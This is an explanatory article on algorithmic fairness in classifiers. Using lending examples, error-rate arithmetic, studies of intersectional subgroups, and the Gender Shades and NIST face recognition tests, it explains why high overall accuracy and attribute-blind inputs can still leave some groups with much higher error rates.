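# Why overall accuracy and removing protected attributes do not make a classifier fair

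## What do accuracy, protected attributes and fairness mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and police forces use them to match faces against a watchlist. These decisions can turn out worse for one social group than for another. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how to detect and address this.

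People who build or buy classifiers often use two simpler tests of fairness. The first is whether the classifier is accurate overall, meaning that it gets a large share of all cases right. The second is whether its inputs exclude race, sex and other protected attributes. FICO, whose credit scores are widely used by US lenders, describes its models in terms of both. It says it selects inputs that are "neutral, objective, and predictive of credit risk performance", and that it never uses characteristics that fair lending law prohibits, or proxies for them. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. FICO leaves out zip codes and all other location data.

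### From inputs to a decision

The inputs to a lender's approval model are the facts it uses about each applicant. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the inputs to Desktop Underwriter, the automated system the company uses to assess US mortgage applications. Some come from the credit report, such as late payments, foreclosures and how much of their available credit borrowers are using. Others come from the loan application, such as the ratio of debt to income, the borrower's cash reserves and the type of property.

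To learn which inputs go with repayment, developers need past cases with a label, which is the recorded outcome the model tries to predict. Somebody has to define an outcome such as "default". In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) studied 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and counted people as in default if they had left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days, on at least one account, in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, then a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, the default rate was 18% under that definition, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

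Training on labeled cases produces a rule that turns inputs into a score, and the lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a defaulted loan loses it *c*, lending to someone who will repay with probability *p* earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender for whom a bad loan costs 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as a missed good one. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.82, which corresponds to a credit score of 620, where 82% of people did not default. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5.

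Until November 2025, Fannie Mae had long required borrowers applying alone through Desktop Underwriter to have a credit score of at least 620. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), new loan files must instead meet a minimum standard that the system derives from its own assessment of credit risk, rather than a single published score.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

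Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants, whose score is an estimated probability of repaying.

| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 160 |

With the threshold at 0.82, the lender approves the top two rows and refuses the rest. Setting decisions against outcomes gives a two-by-two table, to which most of the vocabulary of the subject refers. Here "positive" means repaying, or a prediction of it. (Many credit models call default the positive outcome, which swaps the names of the two errors and causes a good deal of confusion.)

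| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 650 true positives | 50 false positives | 700 |
| Refused | 100 false negatives | 200 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, with every group pooled:

(650 + 200) / 1,000 = 85%

The false positive rate is the share of all actual negatives that the classifier wrongly marks positive. Here it is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan:

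50 / 250 = 20%

The false negative rate is the share of all actual positives that the classifier wrongly marks negative. Here it is the share of would-be repayers who get nothing:

100 / 750 = 13.3%

The denominator of each error rate is a column total in the table, either the number of people who would actually repay or the number who would not. A lender checking its loan book divides by a row total instead, and finds that 650 of the 700 people it approved repaid, or about 93%.

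Lowering the threshold to 0.5 approves the 100 applicants who scored 0.60, of whom 60 would repay. Accuracy rises to 87% and the false negative rate falls to 5.3%, but the false positive rate rises to 36%. The lender with unequal costs would still prefer the higher threshold. If a missed good loan costs 1 and a bad loan costs 82/18, its mistakes cost about 328 at the higher threshold and 450 at the lower. Accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, so a threshold of 0.5 maximizes it when the scores are true probabilities.

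An accuracy between 80% and 90% is realistic for credit. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports 88.2% for a classifier built on FICO score statistics for white and Black borrowers. The invented table gives the lender more information than it would really have, because it includes whether refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender never observes this for its own loans, though credit bureau records of people's other debts provide some of the missing information.

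### Protected attributes and models that do not use them

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Legislatures decide which characteristics count, and they revise those decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the act, recounts in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law in 1976.

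A group is a set of people who share a value of a protected attribute, such as women, or a combination of values, such as women over 60. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. Of all the invented lender's applicants, 75% would repay. The base rates for men and women could both be 75%, or one could be higher and the other lower.

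An attribute-blind model is one that does not receive the protected attribute as an input. The usual name for the policy is fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define as not explicitly using protected attributes in the decision-making process. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) puts the same idea as an equation. If *c* is the classifier, *x* the other inputs and the second slot the protected attribute, the classifier is unaware when

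*c*(*x*, 0) = *c*(*x*, 1) for every *x*

In words: change the applicant's race on the form, leave everything else alone, and the decision stays put.

The condition covers the whole decision, so a lender cannot satisfy it by building a score that ignores the protected attribute and then applying a different cutoff to each group. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) requires that the attribute affect neither the score nor the choice of threshold. Hardt and colleagues compared an unconstrained lender, which sets a cutoff for each racial group at the score where 82% of that group do not default, with a race-blind lender, which sets a single cutoff at the score where 82% of all people do not default.

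Leaving an attribute out of a model is different from not having the data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deliberate omission from cases where the information is missing or the law keeps an organization from collecting it. A company that omits race from its model but holds the data elsewhere can still compare the model's results across races. A company that never collected the data has to estimate race or go without the comparison.

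### Comparing groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness between groups, most of which are variants of three. In the definitions below, *A* is the protected attribute, *Y* is the true outcome (1 means "repays"), *R* is the score and *Ŷ* is the decision (1 means "approved"). Each definition compares any two groups *a* and *b*.

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, means that the classifier approves the same share of each group:

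P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

The invented lender approves 70% of applicants, so it would have to approve 70% of the men and 70% of the women.

Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues named equalized odds, means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

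For people who would default (*y* = 0), the condition equalizes false positive rates across groups. For people who would repay (*y* = 1), it equalizes approval rates, and therefore false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the second requirement, that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

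Calibration by group is a condition on the score itself. It means that, among people with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score within every group. In the notation above, the condition that Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, state is

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = *r*, for every score *r* and every group *a*

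The invented scores are calibrated for the applicants as a whole, because 60 of the 100 people who scored 0.60 would repay. If 50 of those people are women and 50 are men, calibration by group requires that 30 of each would repay. All three definitions have serious defenders, but an imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy them all when base rates differ between groups.

US law distinguishes between two kinds of discrimination. The official manual *Consumer Laws and Regulations* defines both for credit. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats an applicant differently on a prohibited basis such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy has an adverse effect on a protected group, unless the policy meets a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB's 2026 rule no longer recognizes disparate impact under the Equal Credit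 Opportunity Act, but US employment and housing law still does.

### The case for each test

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that, to a first approximation, a model commits disparate treatment when it takes group membership as an input and differentiates on that basis. Removing the protected attribute makes this impossible, because two loan applicants who match on every remaining input get the same decision regardless of race. This guarantee applies to each individual decision, whereas the group criteria concern only rates and averages.

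The guarantee is also easy to check. An auditor can read the list of inputs, or submit the same application twice with only the protected attribute changed. Neither check requires years of repayment records or data on applicants' race. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls this kind of fairness "extremely simple to guarantee". The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* points out that a record of the excluded attributes gives regulators a clear audit trail.

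Law and business practice have both adopted the idea of ignoring protected attributes. myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores* tells consumers that the scores do not consider race, color, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, and that US law prohibits credit scoring from considering them. The Court of Justice of the European Union required insurers to set premiums without regard to gender from December 2012. Ignoring a protected attribute can also cost a business little. In Hardt and colleagues' simulation, a lender that used one cutoff for everybody earned 99.3% of the profit of a lender that set a separate cutoff for each race.

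The argument for overall accuracy is that it is impartial in a different way, because it counts every decision equally. Each of the invented lender's 1,000 decisions adds a tenth of a percentage point to its accuracy if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, whoever the applicant is. The calculation doesn't use the protected attribute. Prejudice can also lower accuracy. If a loan officer overrides the model's approval of 50 creditworthy people because of their religion, those 50 move from the true positives to the false negatives, and accuracy drops from 85% to 80%.

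Defenders of accuracy can also argue that it ties decisions to real outcomes, whereas unaided judgment might rest on a stereotype. Austrian officials made roughly this argument about an algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people, which used gender as an input. Höltgen and Oliver report that the officials dismissed concerns about discrimination, saying that the predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labor market. Someone who reasons this way sees little reason to require the removal of protected attributes, and may think that removing an informative one makes the predictions less accurate.

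A more principled version of the argument starts with a classifier that is right about everyone. Its error rates would be zero in every group, so it would automatically satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed that criterion as a measure of discrimination, say that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it reproduces the actual outcome. They add that the criterion becomes easier to meet as a classifier becomes more accurate.

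## How can a classifier be accurate overall and still fail one group?

A classifier that is 96% accurate is wrong in 4% of cases, but its overall accuracy doesn't show which groups those cases come from. If most of them come from one small group, the classifier can be wrong about much of that group and still be 96% accurate overall.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Everyone in a population belongs to exactly one group *a*, so the chance that the classifier is right about a randomly chosen person splits up as follows:

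P(*Ŷ* = *Y*) = Σ P(*A* = *a*) × P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *A* = *a*), summed over all groups *a*

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group, weighted by each group's share of the population.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 900 belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. The classifier is right about 99% of the large group and 70% of the small group:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.1% + 7.0% = 96.1%

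Suppose a classifier is wrong for 1% of a group of 900 people and 30% of a group of 100. It makes 9 mistakes in the large group and 30 in the small one, so its overall accuracy is 96.1%. The small group is a tenth of the population but has about 77% of the errors. If the classifier worked as well for the small group as for the large one, overall accuracy would be 99%, only 2.9 points higher.

The formula also implies that a group's error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the population. For the small group, this maximum is 3.9% / 0.1 = 39%, which would occur if all 39 mistakes fell on its members. For a group that makes up half the population, an overall accuracy of 96.1% means that accuracy within the group is at least 92.2%. If a group has 39 people or fewer, the classifier could be wrong about every one of them.

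The gap between average accuracy and accuracy in the worst-served group varies widely among real classifiers. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained standard models on seven datasets and measured both. On a registry of hospital patients with acute heart disease, average accuracy was 95.1% and worst-group accuracy was 93.3%. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which hair color is unevenly distributed between men and women, the average was almost the same, at 95.0%, but worst-group accuracy was 57.6%. On chest X-rays, the average was 88.6% and worst-group accuracy was 41.7%, which is lower than random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

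### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Reporting accuracy for each group and requiring equal figures catches the 99% and 70% case but misses others. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 50 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 0 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 0 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 50 |
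| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |

The classifier makes ten mistakes in each group. In Group 1, it approves loans to ten people who will default, and the lender bears most of the cost, though a loan that someone can't repay may hurt the borrower too. In Group 2, it refuses ten people who would have repaid. Only Group 2 loses loans it deserved, and it gets 40 loans while Group 1 gets 60, even though the two groups are equally creditworthy.

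The cause is a second weighted average inside each group:

group accuracy = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

When the base rate is 50%, any false positive and false negative rates that add up to 20% give an accuracy of 90%. The further the base rate is from 50%, the higher one of these rates can be at the same accuracy. In a group where only 5% would repay, a lender that refuses everyone is 95% accurate but has a false negative rate of 100%, because it rejects everyone who would repay.

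### Why training produces gaps

Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing its average loss, where loss measures how bad a prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each group counts toward average loss in proportion to its size, just as it does toward overall accuracy. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), an early account of why minorities get worse predictions, centers on this weighting. It cites speech recognizers that were accurate overall but made systematically more errors on minority accents.

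In one of their examples, the right answer is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the other 10%, the model must give everyone the same answer, and loss is the distance from the right one. If the model answers −1, the loss is 0 for each person in the majority and 2 for each person in the minority, for an average of 0.2. If it answers 0, the loss is 1 for everyone, so the average is 1. Training to minimize average loss therefore picks −1, even if nobody dislikes the minority.

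The gap can also grow through retraining. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service whose users quit more often when it made mistakes about them, and whose developers retrained it on those who remained. The two groups began with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favored the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost no users left. This process requires that people can leave, so it applies better to an autocomplete tool than to a police database.

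A model that has to compromise between groups is only one source of unequal errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

error in group *a* = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the extra error from using a type of model too rigid to represent that best prediction, as when a model has to treat two groups the same way although they need different predictions. Variance is the extra error from training on a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. A more flexible model reduces bias, more examples reduce variance, and only new or better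 inputs reduce noise.

When people blame unrepresentative data, they usually have variance in mind, because small groups supply fewer examples. Recent theory partly supports them. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied a single linear model that serves two groups, comparing the version a developer could build with unlimited data to one built from a finite sample. They found that even when the shortage of data raises overall loss only slightly, it can increase one group's error while reducing the other's. Lenders face this problem because they see many people's applications but relatively few repayment records, and even fewer for some groups.

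Experiments by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, cast doubt on the idea that having too few training examples from a group is the main problem, and found that biased labels did far more damage. For eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, they deleted the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely, then tested the models on data that still included it. They measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model marks positive. The gap widened significantly in only two cases, both between men and women, from 8 to 21 points in census data on income and from 1 to 6 points in a set of chest X-rays. Elsewhere it hardly changed, and in one case it narrowed.

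Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They retrained image and text classifiers on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a skin lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from a source that was missing from its training data. The distance between the two groups in the original model's internal representation, measured between cases with the same label, predicted how much a group's share affected accuracy. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by race or gender had little effect, while balancing it by type of imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

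These findings are compatible with the older account. In the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, the best simple rule for one group was right only half the time for the other, so which group dominated the data mattered a great deal. Where the same patterns hold in both groups, a model can learn them from the majority and apply them to a minority with few examples in the data. Small size hurts a group mainly when the group needs a different rule. The results also suggest that collecting more examples from the worse-off group will sometimes fail to close the gap.

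Noise is harder to fix. Fallah and colleagues cite earlier research finding that credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. A larger sample of those borrowers would not make their scores more informative. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal expected error unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier.

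Noise in an input can produce a gap in error between groups even when the noise is the same for everybody. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that a model trained on a noisy input gives that input too little weight, which pulls predictions toward the average of the whole population. The majority is close to that average because it makes up most of the population. Suppose the true outcome averages 0 in a group of 900 people and 10 in a group of 100, so the overall average is 1, and noise halves the weight on the input. Predictions will then average 0.5 too high for the large group and 4.5 too low for the small one.

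### Gaps that appear only in combinations

Reporting results for each race and for each sex can still miss a failure. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves all Black men and all white women and refuses everyone else. With 250 applicants in each combination, the approvals are:

| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
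| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The results look equal when split by race alone or by sex alone, yet no Black woman gets a loan. If half the people in each combination of race and sex would repay, the false negative rate is 50% for each race and each sex but 100% for Black women. Accuracy does not reveal the problem even when measured separately for each of the four combinations. The classifier is right about half the Black men, because it approves them all and half repay, and about half the Black women, because it refuses them all and half would default.

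The totals agree because each is again a weighted average, here of two cells with errors in opposite directions. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes the general point that equal rates on each separate attribute do not limit the gap between combinations of attributes.

Such a tidy classifier is unlikely in practice, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data, and others have since found more. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a study of models built on government data, a neural network seemed to work well for people in the "Africa" category when the researchers looked at race alone. When they also split the results by religion, combinations that included this category had the highest average errors. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) describes a model with a small racial gap in its errors that was much larger depending on sex. The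 best-known test of combined groups is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face software. Face analysis still has the problem, and *CIFA* (2026) reports a model with 92.3% accuracy overall and 65.9% for the worst combined subgroup.

A combination of attributes can also have a high error rate simply because the effects of each attribute add up. Suppose white men have an error rate of 5%, and being a woman and being Black each add 5 points. Black women then have an error rate of 15%. If the four groups are equal in size, the error rate is 12.5% for women and 7.5% for men, and the gap by race is the same. Reporting the results separately by sex and race reveals a problem but understates it, because the gap between the best and worst groups is 10 points rather than 5. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which concerns how language models treat people with different identities, distinguishes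 additive effects from interactions by adding up the effects of the single attributes and measuring how far each combination departs from the sum. A common shortcut is to flag any combination that fares worse than each of its attributes alone, but this can happen with either additive effects or interactions, so the shortcut doesn't distinguish them.

Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes difficult, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain few people or none. An imperfect classifier also can't give equal results for every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues note, the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup. Someone therefore has to choose which groups to check before looking at the errors.

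### When a more accurate model is better for every group

Building a more accurate model sometimes helps a badly served group, but because overall accuracy is a weighted average, a rise in it guarantees only that at least one group gains. In the example of 900 and 100 people, suppose a new model classifies 899 members of the large group correctly instead of 891, and 65 members of the small group instead of 70. Overall accuracy rises from 96.1% to 96.4%, while the small group's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

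The reply is stronger for a model that has the highest overall accuracy achievable. Any change that raised one group's accuracy without lowering another's would also raise the average, so no such change is possible. But ordinary training may not produce such a model. On the CelebA photographs, Gourabathina and colleagues adjusted the standard model and raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.6% to 82.8%, while the average rose from 95.0% to 95.2%. Where there is a conflict between groups, there are many models that cannot improve for one group without a loss to another, and the one with the highest average weights the groups by size. Fallah and colleagues note that a designer worried about a 10% minority could instead give both groups equal weight.

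Whether overall accuracy conflicts with accuracy for each group depends largely on the inputs. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) show in *Algorithm Design* that if the inputs identify each person's group, the designer can choose the best rule for each group independently, so the most accurate model overall is also the most accurate for every group. (US lending law generally forbids this use of race or sex.) The same holds without group identity if one rule is best for everybody. Better information can also help all groups at once, and Chen and colleagues found that collecting more data could often reduce gaps without sacrificing accuracy. When groups need different rules and the model can't tell the groups apart, making it more accurate for one group may require making it less accurate for another.

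Sometimes the inputs are much more informative about one group, for instance because hospitals keep better records for richer patients. Liang and colleagues call inputs "group-skewed" if even the rule that is best for one group gives that group more errors than the other. In that case, the only way to narrow the gap further may be to increase errors for both groups. Someone who cares enough about equality might accept that, but a defender of accuracy could fairly object.

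Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, tested how gaps between groups change when accuracy improves. They averaged the predictions of ten neural networks, a standard way to improve a classifier, and compared the result with a typical single network. Accuracy rose on every face-analysis task, but some gaps widened and others narrowed. On one dataset, accuracy at telling whether someone was at least 40 rose by 2.2 points, while the gap between men and women in true positive rates widened by 1.7 points. On the same dataset, accuracy at identifying gender rose by 1.4 points and the gap between age groups shrank by 0.7.

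The gap in accuracy between two groups can widen even when the classifier becomes more accurate for both, so a wider gap doesn't prove that the disadvantaged group lost anything. How much the gap matters depends on what the classifier is for. A patient benefits from a more accurate diagnosis even if other patients' diagnoses have improved more. But if a lender has a fixed sum to lend, or an employer has one job to fill, an applicant can be worse off because the model has become better at recognizing good candidates in another group.

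## What did tests of face software find behind the average scores?

Some of the best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from tests of software that analyzes faces. Companies sell this software for several tasks, and a result for one task may not hold for another.

A gender classifier predicts from one photo whether the person is male or female. Face verification compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or goes through a passport gate. Face identification compares one photo with a database of photos, for instance to check whether a visa applicant has applied before under another name.

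A gender classifier learns its two categories in training, but verification and identification software usually has to recognize people who were not in its training data. The software uses a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

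### Guessing sex from a face

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on an existing benchmark, a standard set of test photos. Two such benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, according to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark made for gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin.

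They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries elect many women, and most of their people have skin near the darkest or lightest end of the human range. The portraits were also easy for software to analyze, since most politicians face the camera in reasonable light.

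The researchers sorted people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist decided each final label. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for darker skin because three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. The researchers labeled sex using the same two categories as the products, based on names, titles and appearance.

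The error rates were:

| Group | Share of photos | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(Weighted by group size, the four Face++ figures average about 9.2%, slightly less than the published 10.0%.)

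Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, but each product misclassified at least a fifth of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, both far below its 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Face++ did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so a test on men alone would have shown no gap by skin type.

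The makeup of a benchmark can hide such failures. If IBM's classifier had the same four group error rates on IJB-A, its overall error there would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, without any improvement in the software.

Photo quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Portraits from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits had high resolution and the most consistent pose and lighting. Microsoft's classifier was wrong about 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ and IBM also did far worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because South Africa contributed only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

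It is harder to say whether skin color itself caused the errors. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people came from African parliaments, so skin type was linked with ancestry, hairstyle and dress. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data, but the companies had not disclosed that data.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. Both products had significantly higher overall error in the repeat test than the three tested originally. Face++ and IBM had overall error rates of 10.0% and 12.1% in the original test, so both must have improved considerably. Vendors could evidently reduce these errors quickly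 once someone had measured and published them.

Amazon objected that the researchers had not used the latest version of its software, and that testing how well a product guesses a person's sex cannot show how accurately it recognizes individuals. The second point is right, and government scientists have made it too. It limits how far these results can be extended, but the gender classifiers still made the errors the tests found.

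### Matching faces

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs large public tests of face recognition. NIST's 2019 study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, covers how errors in verification and identification vary between groups. In it, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain that people had widely cited research on gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, even though that research had not tested face recognition.

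The team ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US government collections of police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three sets were mostly good portraits, but border officers took theirs in a hurry. The mugshot records included each person's race. For the other sets, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

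False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. When algorithms compared pairs of photos, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

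Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern. Their false positive rates for East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than for white faces. According to a later NIST talk, some Chinese algorithms produce more false matches in Europe. So inherent difficulty in telling East Asian faces apart doesn't explain the higher rates in most of the other algorithms.

The pattern for false negatives depended on the photos. In the border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest false negative rates. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of any racial group, but the algorithms were more likely to produce a false match for a Black person than for a white person. A claim that face recognition "works worse" for a group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of error.

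These errors also harm different people. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner can try again, but accepting a stranger puts the owner's data at risk. When police search for a wanted person, a false negative may help someone guilty, while a false positive can lead to the arrest of someone innocent. NIST found that Black women had elevated false positive rates in searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots.

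### Why one threshold produces different error rates

A face recognition system normally applies the same threshold to everyone, so in this respect it is attribute-blind. The operator picks a threshold that gives an acceptable false match rate, which is the false positive rate when software compares pairs of photos. This rate is an average over all the pairs in a test, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide large differences between groups.

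Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread. The match threshold is four standard deviations above Group 1's average score, so about 1 in 32,000 pairs from that group falsely match. Group 2's average score is one standard deviation higher, perhaps because the software is worse at telling its members apart. The threshold is therefore only three standard deviations above that group's average, and about 1 in 740 pairs falsely match. Group 2's false match rate is 43 times higher because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift in scores changes the rate by a large factor. If half the pairs come from each group, the overall false match rate is about 1 in 1,450, which is about 22 times Group 1's rate and half of Group 2's.

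A face recognition algorithm's false match rate can differ widely between groups. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother showed results for an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, with its threshold set for a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000 (about 1 in 33,000). Among men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate was 1 in 24,000 for pairs of Polish men and 1 in 1,550 for pairs of Ghanaian men. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), which covers women and other age groups, reports that the same algorithm at the same threshold falsely matched 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

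All of these rates are worse than the nominal one, probably because the nominal rate includes many easy comparisons, such as a young man with an old woman. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing them at random. An impostor would presumably choose a stolen passport belonging to somebody similar, so the nominal rate makes the software look more secure, as well as fairer, than it is.

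A false match rate of 1 in 24,000 or even 1 in 1,550 may sound harmless, but a search compares one face with thousands or millions of others. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula. If the false match rate is *f* and the database contains *N* people, the chance that someone who isn't in the database will match at least one person who is comes to

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

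If a database contains *N* people and each comparison has a false match rate of *f*, a search for someone who isn't in the database has roughly an *N* × *f* chance of producing a false match, as long as *N* × *f* is small. In an example from NIST, a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women never match men. A woman who isn't in the database then has an 18% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, although women are only a fifth of the database.

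The formula assumes that a search consists of *N* separate comparisons. Most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores so that the false positive rate stays about the same regardless of the database's size, which also reduces the differences between groups.

Some police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, whether or not the right person is among them. A search for anyone who isn't in the database therefore returns only false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. An investigator has to decide whether any of the faces is a match, and the investigator's mistakes are the ones that matter.

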